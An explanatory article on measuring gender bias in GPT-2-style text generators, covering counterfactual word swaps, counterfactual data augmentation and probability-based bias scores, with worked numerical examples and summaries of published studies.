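# Measuring gender bias in GPT-2-style text generation with counterfactual word swaps and probability comparisons

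## What does it mean to measure gender bias in a text generator?

Text generators learn from large amounts of human writing, and their output reproduces patterns in how that writing describes women and men. Researchers measure these patterns in two main ways. In a counterfactual word swap, they replace each gendered word in a text with its counterpart ("he" with "she"), leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the output changes. In a probability comparison, they compare the probabilities that the generator gives to gendered words, or to words such as "nurse" and "engineer". Much of the early work used GPT-2, a text generator from 2019.

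### GPT-2 and next-token probabilities

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that gives a probability to every possible next token after a piece of text. A token is a word or part of one, and GPT-2 has a fixed list of 50,257 of them. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which says it was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The model comes in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some papers call the smallest one "117M", the figure that Radford and colleagues first gave.

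GPT-2 only continues text, so if it is given a question, it may well produce more questions. A researcher has to write the beginning of a sentence and look at what follows, which is why so many GPT-2 tests are unfinished sentences. Later models are also trained to follow instructions, so a researcher can ask one for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a nurse. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) did this with seven such models.

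Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.004 after the prompt "He works as a" and 0.02 after "She works as a" (the numbers are invented). "Nurse" is then five times as likely after "She". Researchers usually work with the natural logarithms of such probabilities, called log-probabilities, which here are −5.52 and −3.91. The difference between them is 1.61, the logarithm of 5.

Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer text is a product. Each token's probability depends on everything before it:

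p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

If "software" has probability 0.01 after "He works as a", and "engineer" has probability 0.6 after "He works as a software", then multiplying the two gives "software engineer" a probability of 0.006. Log-probabilities are added instead, so the same calculation is −4.61 + (−0.51) = −5.12, which is the natural logarithm of 0.006.

To generate text, the program picks one token, adds it to the prompt, and repeats. The rule for picking tokens is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Often a temperature setting first makes the probabilities more even or less even, or a top-k rule first discards all but the k most likely tokens. With plain sampling, 1,000 continuations of each prompt would start with "nurse" about 4 times for "He" and 20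 times for "She". Greedy decoding might never produce the word for either prompt, so a study's decoding rule can affect its bias score.

### The edit and the outcome

Word swaps and probability comparisons can be combined because they involve separate decisions. A researcher chooses what to change in the input, such as a gendered word, and also chooses an outcome measure, which is what to compare afterwards. The outcome measure might be a token's probability or a feature of the generated text, such as its sentiment.

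A single measurement can use both a swap and a probability. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, did this before GPT-2 existed. They built matched pairs, each consisting of a text and its swapped version, and defined bias as the average difference in score across the pairs:

B = E[ s(a) − s(b) ]

Here a and b are the two members of a pair and s is any scoring function the researcher chooses. For language models, Lu and colleagues used the log-probability of an occupation after a gendered opening. In their illustration, "doctor" scores −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", a gap of 0.05, so "doctor" is about 5% more likely after "He is a". "Nurse" scores −8.99 and −8.97, a gap of 0.02 in favour of "She is a". To summarise many occupations, they averaged the absolute gaps, which gives 0.035 for these two. A plain average would give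 0.015, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel.

Other researchers also swap gendered words but measure a different outcome. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 openings such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as" and sampled continuations. They scored each one for "regard", their term for how favourably a text leads readers to see the group it mentions.

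Gender bias can also be measured without a gender swap, using prompts that name no gender. For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues collected at least 100 continuations of each prompt, such as "The criminal was", and sorted them into male, female and genderless. A test that Lum and colleagues adapted from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, takes a fragment such as "accountant is", adds up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "his", "boy") and of female ones, and compares the totals.

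| | Outcome: a probability | Outcome: a feature of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered word swapped in the prompt | Lu and colleagues: "doctor" after "He is a" and "She is a" | Sheng and colleagues: regard after "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as" |
| No gendered word in the prompt | Lum and colleagues: male and female words after "accountant is" | Solaiman and colleagues: gender of the person described after "The criminal was" |

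The two rows of the table can disagree because a model that writes "he" more often than "she" in general will tend to look male-leaning on almost any occupation in the bottom row. Lu and colleagues put the pronoun in the prompt to keep its overall frequency out of the score.

This is also why it makes little sense to ask whether swaps or probabilities are the better method. A study of regard after swapped prompts and a study of pronoun probabilities after job titles differ in both the edit and the outcome measure, so if their results conflict, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. A more informative comparison changes only one of the two. A researcher can apply two outcome measures to the same matched pairs, or keep one outcome measure and try several kinds of edit. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, collected data that allow the second comparison. They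 extracted job titles from GPT-2's continuations of "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a", and of prompts that began with popular male and female first names.

The columns also overlap. Lum and colleagues point out that counting the first words of enough sampled continuations recovers the next-word probabilities, as the counts of 4 and 20 nurses did above. The columns differ for longer texts, where an outcome such as sentiment depends on a whole passage and can't be read from the probability of a single token. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) call differences in word probabilities "local" bias and differences across a whole span of text "global" bias. They also separate a dataset from the metric applied to it, since papers often give both the same name although the same sentences can be scored in several ways.

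### Swapping words in training data

Word swaps are also used in training, which is easy to confuse with their use in testing. In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), a term from Lu and colleagues, developers add swapped copies of training texts to the training data to weaken the model's gendered associations. If the data contain "She is a nurse", CDA adds "He is a nurse". Swapping words in a test prompt doesn't change the model and only shows how it responds.

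A study can use word swaps to reduce bias without also using them to measure it. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further on original and swapped texts, then tested it with unswapped prompts about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". They counted how many continuations leaned male and how many leaned female, and divided the smaller count by the larger, so that 1 means parity. The ratio, averaged over groups of professions, rose from 0.56 to 0.90. Research on CDA continues, and *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* appeared in February 2026.

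### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Papers on bias often call a measure "intrinsic" or "extrinsic". The words had a clear meaning in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic measure was calculated from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. It could be, for instance, how much closer male words lay to career words than female words did. An extrinsic measure was the difference in how well an application built on those embeddings performed for different groups. A hiring classifier that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men would do badly on it.

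The distinction matters because intrinsic measures are easy to compute, and people use them hoping that they predict extrinsic ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. That result probably understates the relationship a little. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists matched to the application, so that both measures concerned the same bias. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but little or none for hate speech detection. The correlation can also depend on the test data. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with extrinsic ones showed almost no correlation (r² = 0.025) when the researchers computed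 it on a different dataset.

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted with GPT-2 and its successors. Lum and colleagues trace how some papers came to count token probabilities as intrinsic, while others used the word for everything measured before fine-tuning (further training for a particular job). Gallegos and colleagues instead sort metrics by whether they use the model's embeddings, probabilities or generated text, and this has become the usual classification. The older terms are still useful in a loose sense, with "intrinsic" for a property of the model itself and "extrinsic" for its behaviour in a practical task.

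A sampled continuation of "She works as a" fits neither label well, because it is generated text but hardly anyone has a use for it. Lum and colleagues think it matters more whether a test is realistic. They compared three short, artificial tests with three tasks closer to real use: bedtime stories, sketches of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English. The least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance.

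### Associations, disparities and harms

A gendered association is a statistical link between gendered words and other content. For example, a model has one if "nurse" is five times as likely after "She works as a" as after "He works as a". A disparity is a gap between groups on an outcome where some values are better than others, such as an error rate or a job applicant's score. A harm requires that someone end up worse off.

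The results of Kirk and colleagues show how easily association, disparity and harm overlap. More than 90% of GPT-2's mentions of "software engineer" came from prompts about men, which is an association. Half of the output for women consisted of 8 job titles, against 16 for men, which is arguably a disparity. It is harder to say whether either is harmful. For most occupations, the model's gender skew resembled that of the US workforce in 2019, and where it differed, it tended to be closer to parity. Kirk and colleagues ask whether a language model should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them, which can't be settled by measurement.

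Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, sort harms into two kinds. Allocational harms arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harms arise when a system demeans a group, shows it in a less favourable light or fails to recognise that it exists. On this view, a text generator that repeatedly portrays women as maids and babysitters can cause representational harm even if nobody loses a job because of it.

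Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Some papers measured stereotypes but justified the work by hypothetical effects on résumé screening, which they did not measure. Much of the work on GPT-2 has the same problem. A gap in the probability of "engineer" is direct evidence of what the model associates with men and women, but very weak evidence of how a hiring tool would treat them.

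Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether a model's associations predict its decisions, using eight current models and social class in place of gender. The models first divided 100 points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. They then judged invented applicants whose files were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions barely changed. For five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was small enough to count as practically zero (within a tenth of a standard deviation). Across models, the strength of the association and the size of the effect correlated at only 0.20, though this estimate is very imprecise with eight data points. Gender may also behave differently from Chilean surnames. Still, the results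 are a good reason not to assume that an association score predicts decisions.

### Why GPT-2 became the usual test model

GPT-2 became the standard subject largely because anyone could get it. OpenAI first released only the smallest version, citing the risk of misuse, but by November 2019 it had also published the largest, with code and model weights. Researchers could therefore see every next-token probability and sample as much text as they needed. Sheng and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it was public, widely used and trained on a large amount of data. Its popularity also gave the results some practical relevance. The smallest version was the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2021, with 526,000 downloads that month according to Kirk and colleagues. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues,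 2022) reported more than 5 million downloads in a single month.

Those scores describe a small model without instruction training, trained on web pages from links posted no later than December 2017, so they don't show what a 2026 model will write. The methods are still more useful than the scores, but they don't always apply unchanged to newer models. In the study by Abdullah X, for example, the models wrote out the 100 points as an answer to a question. The points look like probabilities, but they are generated text and may not match the next-token probabilities that a researcher can read directly from GPT-2.

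## How are counterfactual word swaps made, and when do they produce bad sentences?

A program can swap gendered words using a list of word pairs and a find-and-replace rule. This often works, but it can produce bad sentences because some gendered words don't have exactly one counterpart, and changing one word often requires changing another. Most later work builds on Lu and colleagues' procedure, which has a naive and a grammatical version.

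### The naive and grammatical swaps

The naive swap has three steps:

1. Take a two-way dictionary of gendered words, in which "actor" leads to "actress" and "actress" leads back to "actor".
2. Look up every word of the text.
3. Replace each match with its partner and keep all other words.

The grammatical swap adds two rules. One replaces "her" with "him" when it is an object, as in "thanked her", and with "his" when it is a possessive, as in "her brother". The program distinguishes the two uses by the word's part-of-speech tag, a grammatical label. In the other direction, "him" and "his" both become "her".

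Under the other rule, the program keeps a gendered word if it refers to the same person as a proper name. Otherwise, "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth." The rule also applies to pronouns, so "Elizabeth said she was tired" stays as it is.

In the sentence "The actress told her brother that Queen Elizabeth had thanked her", the last word refers to the actress. Without part-of-speech tags, the naive swap must replace every "her" with the same word, here "his".

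| Original word | Naive swap | Grammatical swap |
|---|---|---|
| actress | actor | actor |
| her (brother) | his | his |
| brother | sister | sister |
| Queen | King | Queen |
| (thanked) her | his | him |

The naive swap produces "The actor told his sister that King Elizabeth had thanked his." The grammatical result is "The actor told his sister that Queen Elizabeth had thanked him." Pairing "her" with "him" instead would fix "thanked his" but produce "told him sister".

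The grammatical version requires each word's part of speech and information about which expressions refer to the same person. Lu and colleagues could take this from labels in their coreference dataset. Web text like GPT-2's training data has no such labels, so other software has to predict them, and its errors cause incorrect swaps.

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which further complicates swapping. It has different tokens for "he", "He" and "he" after a space, so Gupta and colleagues had to list such variants separately. "Father" and "mother" are one token each, but the words in some other pairs split into different numbers of tokens. Swapping them shifts the tokens that follow, which complicates token-by-token comparison of the original and swapped texts.

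### The formal definition of CDA

Lu and colleagues call any rule that turns a text into its counterpart an intervention, written c. Applied to a text x, it gives the matched pair (x, c(x)). If D is a set of training examples, each with a text x and a correct answer y, then counterfactual data augmentation produces

D/c = D ∪ { (c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D }

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps every original example x and adds its swapped version c(x) with the same answer y. In coreference resolution, y specifies which expressions refer to the same entity, and that shouldn't depend on gender. A language model is trained on text alone, with no y, so CDA just adds c(x).

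The formula does not require c(x) to be a good sentence. Lu and colleagues say that the two texts should differ only in gender, or close to it, and they assume that a properly made swap leaves the answer correct. They tested the quality of the swaps indirectly, by training a small language model on a dataset of 36,718 sentences, about 7,579 of them with a gendered word, and measuring its perplexity on unaltered text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the model predicts the text better. It was 83.39 without CDA, 84.03 with grammatical swaps and 83.63 with naive ones. Lu and colleagues attribute the slightly lower perplexity of naive swaps compared with grammatical ones to chance. With so few gendered sentences, perplexity probably could not distinguish good swaps from bad ones.

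### Unequal pairs and gaps in the list

The published list has 124 pairs. Many are fine, such as "father" and "mother", but "governor" is paired with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses". "The governor signed the bill" becomes "The matron signed the bill", which changes the person's job as well as their gender. "Mr" becomes "Mrs", which implies that the person is married, and "bachelor" becomes "spinster", which is not a neutral word for an unmarried woman.

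Other pairs on the list treat a neutral word as male, such as "manager" and "manageress", "poet" and "poetess", and "murderer" and "murderess". The naive swap turns "The manager said she was late" into "The manageress said he was late", which introduces a contradiction. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) warns that the "manager" pair may be counterproductive because it perpetuates a male reading of a word that has become neutral.

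The list also has odd gaps. It includes "gentleman" but not "gentlemen", and it pairs "ladies" with "lords", so "ladies and gentlemen" becomes "lords and gentlemen". It swaps "tutors" but not "tutor". It also lacks "himself" and "herself", so "He taught himself" becomes "She taught himself".

A longer list covers some of the missing words, but the added pairs can have the same defects. Gupta and colleagues added about 60 pairs, including "feminism" with "masculism" and "lesbians" with "gays". "Masculism" is a rare word with a different political history from "feminism", and "gays" often includes women. Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention that some words, such as "uterus" and "breastfeed", have no partner, and they point out that any list of pairs leaves out non-binary people.

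### Wrong senses, unswapped names and false facts

Even a perfect word list would fail on words with several senses. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran a dictionary swap on short professional biographies. It changed one woman's Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy to "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Part-of-speech tags don't help, because "bachelor" is a noun whether it means a degree or an unmarried man.

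Her first name also stayed the same, a common error when a program swaps pronouns and ignores names. Gupta and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen sentences from their swapped training data and found 22 wrong, or 4.4%, which is where their figure of 96% correct comes from. Most errors were mismatches between names and pronouns, as in a report on the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia in which "she only allowed 1 hit".

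For a simple dictionary method, 96% is a good result, though with 500 sentences the true error rate could be about 3% to 7%. If errors were independent, a document of 20 such sentences would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. A lenient reader can also count a sentence as correct even if "governor" has turned into "matron".

Swapping can also make true statements false. In one biography that Tokpo and Calders processed, it changed the title of a children's book from *King Bob's New Clothes* to *Queen Lula's New Clothes*. Such a sentence is grammatical and may be harmless in a test of pronouns, but a model trained on it learns a false title. For *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of coreference resolution, annotators discarded any swap that contradicted common knowledge, such as one that gave a historical person the opposite gender. Researchers can also exclude troublesome texts before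 swapping. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, swaps gender and first name together but leaves out pregnancy and complaints such as prostate or ovarian problems.

Words that no swap list would include can still imply gender. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that swaps whole novels by rule, gives the example of cheekbones, which suggest a man when someone is shaving them. The project's editors read the whole swapped text of *The Great Gatsby* and changed about 38 of its 3,407 sentences by hand. They changed only about 15 of 7,104 in *Pride and Prejudice*, but they read only excerpts of it, so the lower figure may partly reflect less checking.

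*Matriarchy Classics* favors rules over language models because a model can change any word, including genderless ones, while a rule changes only the gendered words on its list. This advantage holds only if the listed words are gendered wherever they occur. "Bachelor" is not gendered in the name of a degree, so a rule turned "Bachelor of Accountancy" into "Spinster of Accountancy".

### Swapping names and avoiding duplicates

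Lu and colleagues do not swap pronouns that refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed that this can strengthen the associations CDA is supposed to weaken. Suppose a text introduces Tom and then says he is "a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the program does not swap it, and the augmented data contain the same male executive twice.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent first names for each gender from US Social Security records and gave each a fixed partner. Partners should be about equally common and about equally specific to one gender. Matching only by frequency might pair "Taylor", which both men and women use, with "John". Some male Taylors would then become Johns with female pronouns. Matching only by gender-specificity might pair "James" with the rare name "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear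 mostly in contexts that used to be about James and would become a new marker of them. They therefore plotted each name by how often people had given it to each gender, and used a standard matching algorithm to minimize the total distance between partners.

If the program swaps names along with pronouns, it no longer needs to work out who "he" refers to. It does need software that recognises names, because "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words, and each name must be in its list. When a name is missing, Lu and colleagues' rule leaves the person's gender unchanged, while the name-swapping method changes the pronouns but not the name, as happened to Memory. With a list of US names, this will happen more often to people from elsewhere.

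The same paper proposes replacing texts instead of adding copies, because duplicating a corpus distorts its statistics. For example, almost every word then occurs an even number of times, and hardly any word occurs just once. In counterfactual data substitution, the program keeps only one version of each document, which it swaps with a probability of one half. From 1,000 documents, CDA makes 2,000, while substitution keeps 1,000, about 500 of them swapped. Training is faster, but the balance is only approximate because the swaps are random. The program swaps whole documents so that a person doesn't change gender halfway through one.

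Hall Maudslay and colleagues checked the results by training word embeddings on the swapped text. These embeddings matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as ordinary ones did (a correlation of 0.380 against 0.385 on news text). This shows that the swaps did little overall damage, but the test doesn't check individual sentences, and Tokpo and Calders found the phrase "Spinster of Accountancy" in this method's output.

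### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman. A program that swaps only the noun produces "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, devised a method that carries the change through the sentence:

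1. Parse the sentence to find each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tags and the words it depends on.
2. Change the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other tags have to change.
4. Rewrite each affected word in its new form.

The third step uses a probability model over all the tags m of a sentence, given its parse tree T and parts of speech p:

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

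The product runs over the links in the tree, each of which connects two words i and j by a grammatical relation ℓ. The factor ψ is large when the tags of two linked words are compatible, for example when an adjective agrees with its noun. The factor φ is larger when a word keeps its original tag, which discourages unnecessary changes.

Native speakers swapped 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand to provide a standard for comparison. The program produced the right word form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures overstate how well the method works, because most words didn't need to change. Of the grammatical tags that needed to change, the program changed only 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. Simple hand-written agreement rules changed 51% and 40%, so the method is still a clear improvement.

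The method often fails on phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), where it may make the engineer female and leave the writer male because it doesn't detect that both nouns refer to the same person. It also can't distinguish "alemán" meaning a German man from "alemán" meaning the German language. The method needs parsed training data for each language. The number of copies can also grow quickly, because the program makes a separate version for each combination of genders, and a sentence with three nouns for people has eight combinations.

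Zmigrod and colleagues also showed that training on naive swaps can make a model favor ungrammatical text. A Spanish language model trained on ordinary text gave "El ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer) a log-probability of −27.6 and the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" −32.2. After training with naive swaps, the values were −27.8 and −27.1, so the ungrammatical phrase had become more likely. With their own method, the values were −28.5 and −33.5. English has much less grammatical agreement, so naive swaps probably do less harm there.

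### Rewriting by a model

A language model can use the context of a sentence, so it should in principle avoid most of these errors. But it may also change parts of the sentence that have nothing to do with gender.

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) asked a Google chat model to rewrite online comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". They studied religion, sexual orientation and transgender identity rather than swaps between "he" and "she", but theirs is the most careful human check of any of these methods. The model wrote up to 16 versions of each comment, and software picked the most promising one. Three of the researchers then judged whether that version was fluent, had lost all reference to the group, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and stayed close to its meaning.

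On comments about Islam, 62.3% of the model's rewrites passed, against 84.5% for plain word substitution. The model's sentences were nearly always fluent, but more than a quarter still referred to Islam. On the other three topics the two methods did about equally well, though with only 20 substituted comments per topic. Part of the problem was how the software chose between versions, since better choices would have raised the model's overall success rate to about 75%. The model could also make changes that a word list can't. In a comment about Muslim women and headscarves, it replaced "headscarves" with "yarmulkes" and also changed "woman" to "man", which kept the sentence plausible. That works well in a test of religious bias, but it shows that a rewrite can change a second attribute, in this case gender, without being asked to.

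Tokpo and Calders trained a model specifically to change the gender of a text. They had no good pairs of original and swapped sentences to train it on, so they made some by repairing dictionary swaps. One model flagged words that looked out of place, another filled in replacements, and a third removed texts whose gender hadn't changed. They then trained a text generator on the repaired pairs, with an added penalty when its output kept the original gender. Without the repairs, the share of biographies that changed gender fell from 99% to 66%. *FairFlow* (2024), a later method with an automatically compiled dictionary, likewise reports that a model trained on faulty swaps copies the faults.

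The resulting generator writes "herself" where the dictionary left "himself", and it can swap names that the dictionary missed. But it also makes new mistakes, such as changing "Bachelor of Nursing" to "Master of Nursing" and the cookbook title "Eat This Again" to "Eat That Again". These are harder to spot than an error like "Spinster of Accountancy" because the sentences still read naturally.

The automatic checks that Tokpo and Calders used would miss them too. A classifier judged whether each text had changed gender, and a small version of GPT-2 measured perplexity. On biographies, the generator's texts had a perplexity of 59.7, compared with 59.8 for the dictionary method with name swaps. On online comments, they had a perplexity of 92.8, lower than the 100.8 of the human originals, which contained many typing errors. So a low perplexity partly reflects tidier text. GPT-2's gendered associations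 may also distort the score, because a good sentence about a male nurse can score worse than an equally good one about a female nurse. Tokpo and Calders acknowledge that they did no formal human evaluation.

People can write the swaps themselves, but this costs much more. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), crowdworkers helped produce 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts, 70% of them about gender, and four experts audited the quality. The pairs were meant mainly to train a model that could do the rewriting.

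Current language models can follow much more detailed instructions. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It prompts a model to change the gender of the writer, the other party or both, with as few edits as possible. The writer's partner changes gender only if the writer does, and bystanders keep theirs. Dictionary swaps can't make these distinctions because they change every gendered word, whoever the word refers to.

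*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* starts with an ordinary dictionary swap, then uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase the sentence and add context to make it more natural. The model to be trained on these texts then helps filter them. For each text, the program samples several rephrasings, groups them by meaning, and calculates how widely the probability spreads across the groups. It drops the 30% of texts with the widest spread.

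Training on ordinary CDA texts lowered the share of test items on which GPT-2 rated a meaningful continuation as more likely than a meaningless one from 77.5% to 69.6%, while the new method lowered it only to 75.3%. This suggests that the new method's texts are better training material, but not that its swaps are correct. A text can be easy for GPT-2 to predict and still contain a wrong pronoun, and the filter may throw out good sentences because they are complex. Running a large model over a whole corpus also takes a lot of computation. The added context makes the new text differ from the original in more than gender, which may be acceptable in training data but makes the method a poor way to produce matched pairs for a test.

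## How are gendered associations calculated from a model's probabilities?

Given two texts that differ in a gendered word, researchers can compare the next-token probabilities GPT-2 assigns after each one. The arithmetic is simple, but researchers also have to decide which probabilities to compare, how to average them and how to treat job titles that take several tokens. Each decision can change the result for the same model.

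### Gender first or occupation first

A gender-first prompt such as "She is a" contains the gendered word, and the researcher reads off the probability of an occupation. An occupation-first prompt such as "The nurse said that" contains the job, and the researcher reads off the probabilities of "he" and "she". Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(nurse | she) / p(nurse | he) = [ p(she | nurse) / p(he | nurse) ] ÷ [ p(she) / p(he) ]

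The final ratio is the base rate, meaning how common "she" is compared with "he" in general. Take an invented collection of 1,000 sentences about people's jobs, 600 of them about men and 400 about women:

| Job | Sentences about men | Sentences about women | Gender first | Occupation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 6 | 20 | 1% of men, 5% of women | 77% of nurses are women |
| Teacher | 60 | 40 | 10% of men, 10% of women | 60% of teachers are men |

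Nursing is five times as common among the women as among the men. The ratio of female to male nurses is 3.33, and dividing that by the ratio of women to men overall (400 to 600) also gives 5. Teaching is equally common in both groups, but most teachers are men because most of the sentences are about men. An occupation-first test would therefore show a male lean for "teacher", while a gender-first test would show none.

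Bayes' rule works here because all the counts come from the same sentences. It doesn't relate GPT-2's probability of "nurse" after "She is a" to its probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", because these prompts begin different sentences. People write "She is a nurse" to introduce someone, while "The nurse said that" typically comes from a story or a news report. The pronoun may also refer to someone other than the nurse, as in "The nurse said that he could go home", where "he" is probably a patient. A model can therefore show opposite gender associations on the two prompts without its probabilities being inconsistent.

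### Score bias

Lu and colleagues use gender-first prompts. Here are their log-probabilities for "doctor" and "nurse" converted into ordinary probabilities:

| Occupation | After "He is a" | After "She is a" | Log-probability gap | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.0000601 | 0.0000571 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Nurse | 0.000125 | 0.000127 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

The ratio is the exponential of the gap, so the same gap means the same ratio whether the word is common or rare.

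Lu and colleagues average the gaps in two stages. For each occupation o, they average over the templates t and keep the signs. Then they average over occupations and ignore the signs:

B(o) = average over t of [ ln p(o | t with male word) − ln p(o | t with female word) ]

Aggregate bias = average over o of | B(o) |

For "doctor" and "nurse", the signed average was 0.015 and the absolute average was 0.035. The difference can be much larger, as it was for a coreference model that Lu and colleagues also scored. After counterfactual data augmentation, that model's signed average was 0.07 and its absolute average was 0.93, so a reader who saw only the signed average would think the bias had almost disappeared. When they also removed gender from the model's word embeddings before and after training, the averages became −2.89 and 2.89. The two were equal in size because every occupation now leaned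 female.

The absolute average is also flawed. It can't fall below zero, so random differences between prompts push it up even in a model with no consistent lean. Lu and colleagues' language model scored 0.054, or about 5.5% for a typical occupation, over just four templates: "He is a", "The man is a" and the same two without capitals. With so few templates, it is hard to tell how much of such a small gap comes from gender and how much from the wording.

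### Skew, neutrality and stereotype

The "accountant is" test that Lum and colleagues use is occupation-first. They rescale the total probabilities of its 11 male and 11 female next words so that the two sum to 1. If pₘ and p_f are the rescaled totals for an occupation, two of their scores are:

Skew = average of (pₘ − p_f)

Neutrality = average of | pₘ − p_f |

Despite its name, a high neutrality score means that the model is far from neutral. A third score takes account of which gender people associate with each job:

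Stereotype = average of (pₛ − pₐ)

Here pₛ is the probability of the stereotypical outcome and pₐ that of the opposite one. In their short test for this score, Lum and colleagues apply it to sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". They ask the model whom "he" refers to, repeat the question with "she", and compare the probabilities of the correct answer, "physician". The formula works equally well for the gender shares of single occupations, as in these four invented models:

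| Model | Engineer, male/female | Nurse, male/female | Skew | Neutrality | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80/20 | 20/80 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 20/80 | 80/20 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 80/20 | 80/20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A associates engineers with men and nurses with women, yet it has the same skew as model D, which makes no gender distinction. A and D differ in neutrality, but A has the same neutrality score as model B, which reverses the stereotypes. Reporting only one of the three scores can therefore make a quite biased model look unbiased.

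Rescaling also hides how much total probability the gendered words had. If male words have a total probability of 0.0008 after "accountant is" and female words 0.0002, the result is 80/20, although 99.9% of the probability lies on other words. This is a concern with such a prompt because the natural way to mention gender is "accountant is a man", where the next word is "a", which counts as neither male nor female. The test therefore depends on unlikely continuations such as "accountant is his".

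Log-probability gaps are also more sensitive to extreme cases than differences in probability. An 80/20 split gives a difference of 0.6 and a log gap of 1.39. At 99/1 the figures are 0.98 and 4.60, and at 99.9/0.1 they are 0.998 and 6.91. Between the last two splits, the log gap grows by half while the difference hardly changes. A few occupations with very lopsided splits can therefore dominate an average of log gaps but not an average of differences.

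### Correcting for the base rate

An occupation-first score mixes the association with the base rate of "he" and "she". Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction. They designed it for BERT, a masked language model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides. For "programmer" the procedure is:

1. Find the probability of "he" in the blank of "___ is a programmer".
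2. Blank out the job as well, and find the probability of "he" in the first blank of "___ is a ___".
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract.

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.10 in "___ is a programmer", and 0.30 and 0.10 when "programmer" is also blank. Before the correction, "he" is six times as likely as "she". Dividing each probability by its value with both words blank gives 2 for "he" and 1 for "she", so the corrected score is ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69. If the model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, this score would equal the gender-first gap for "programmer".

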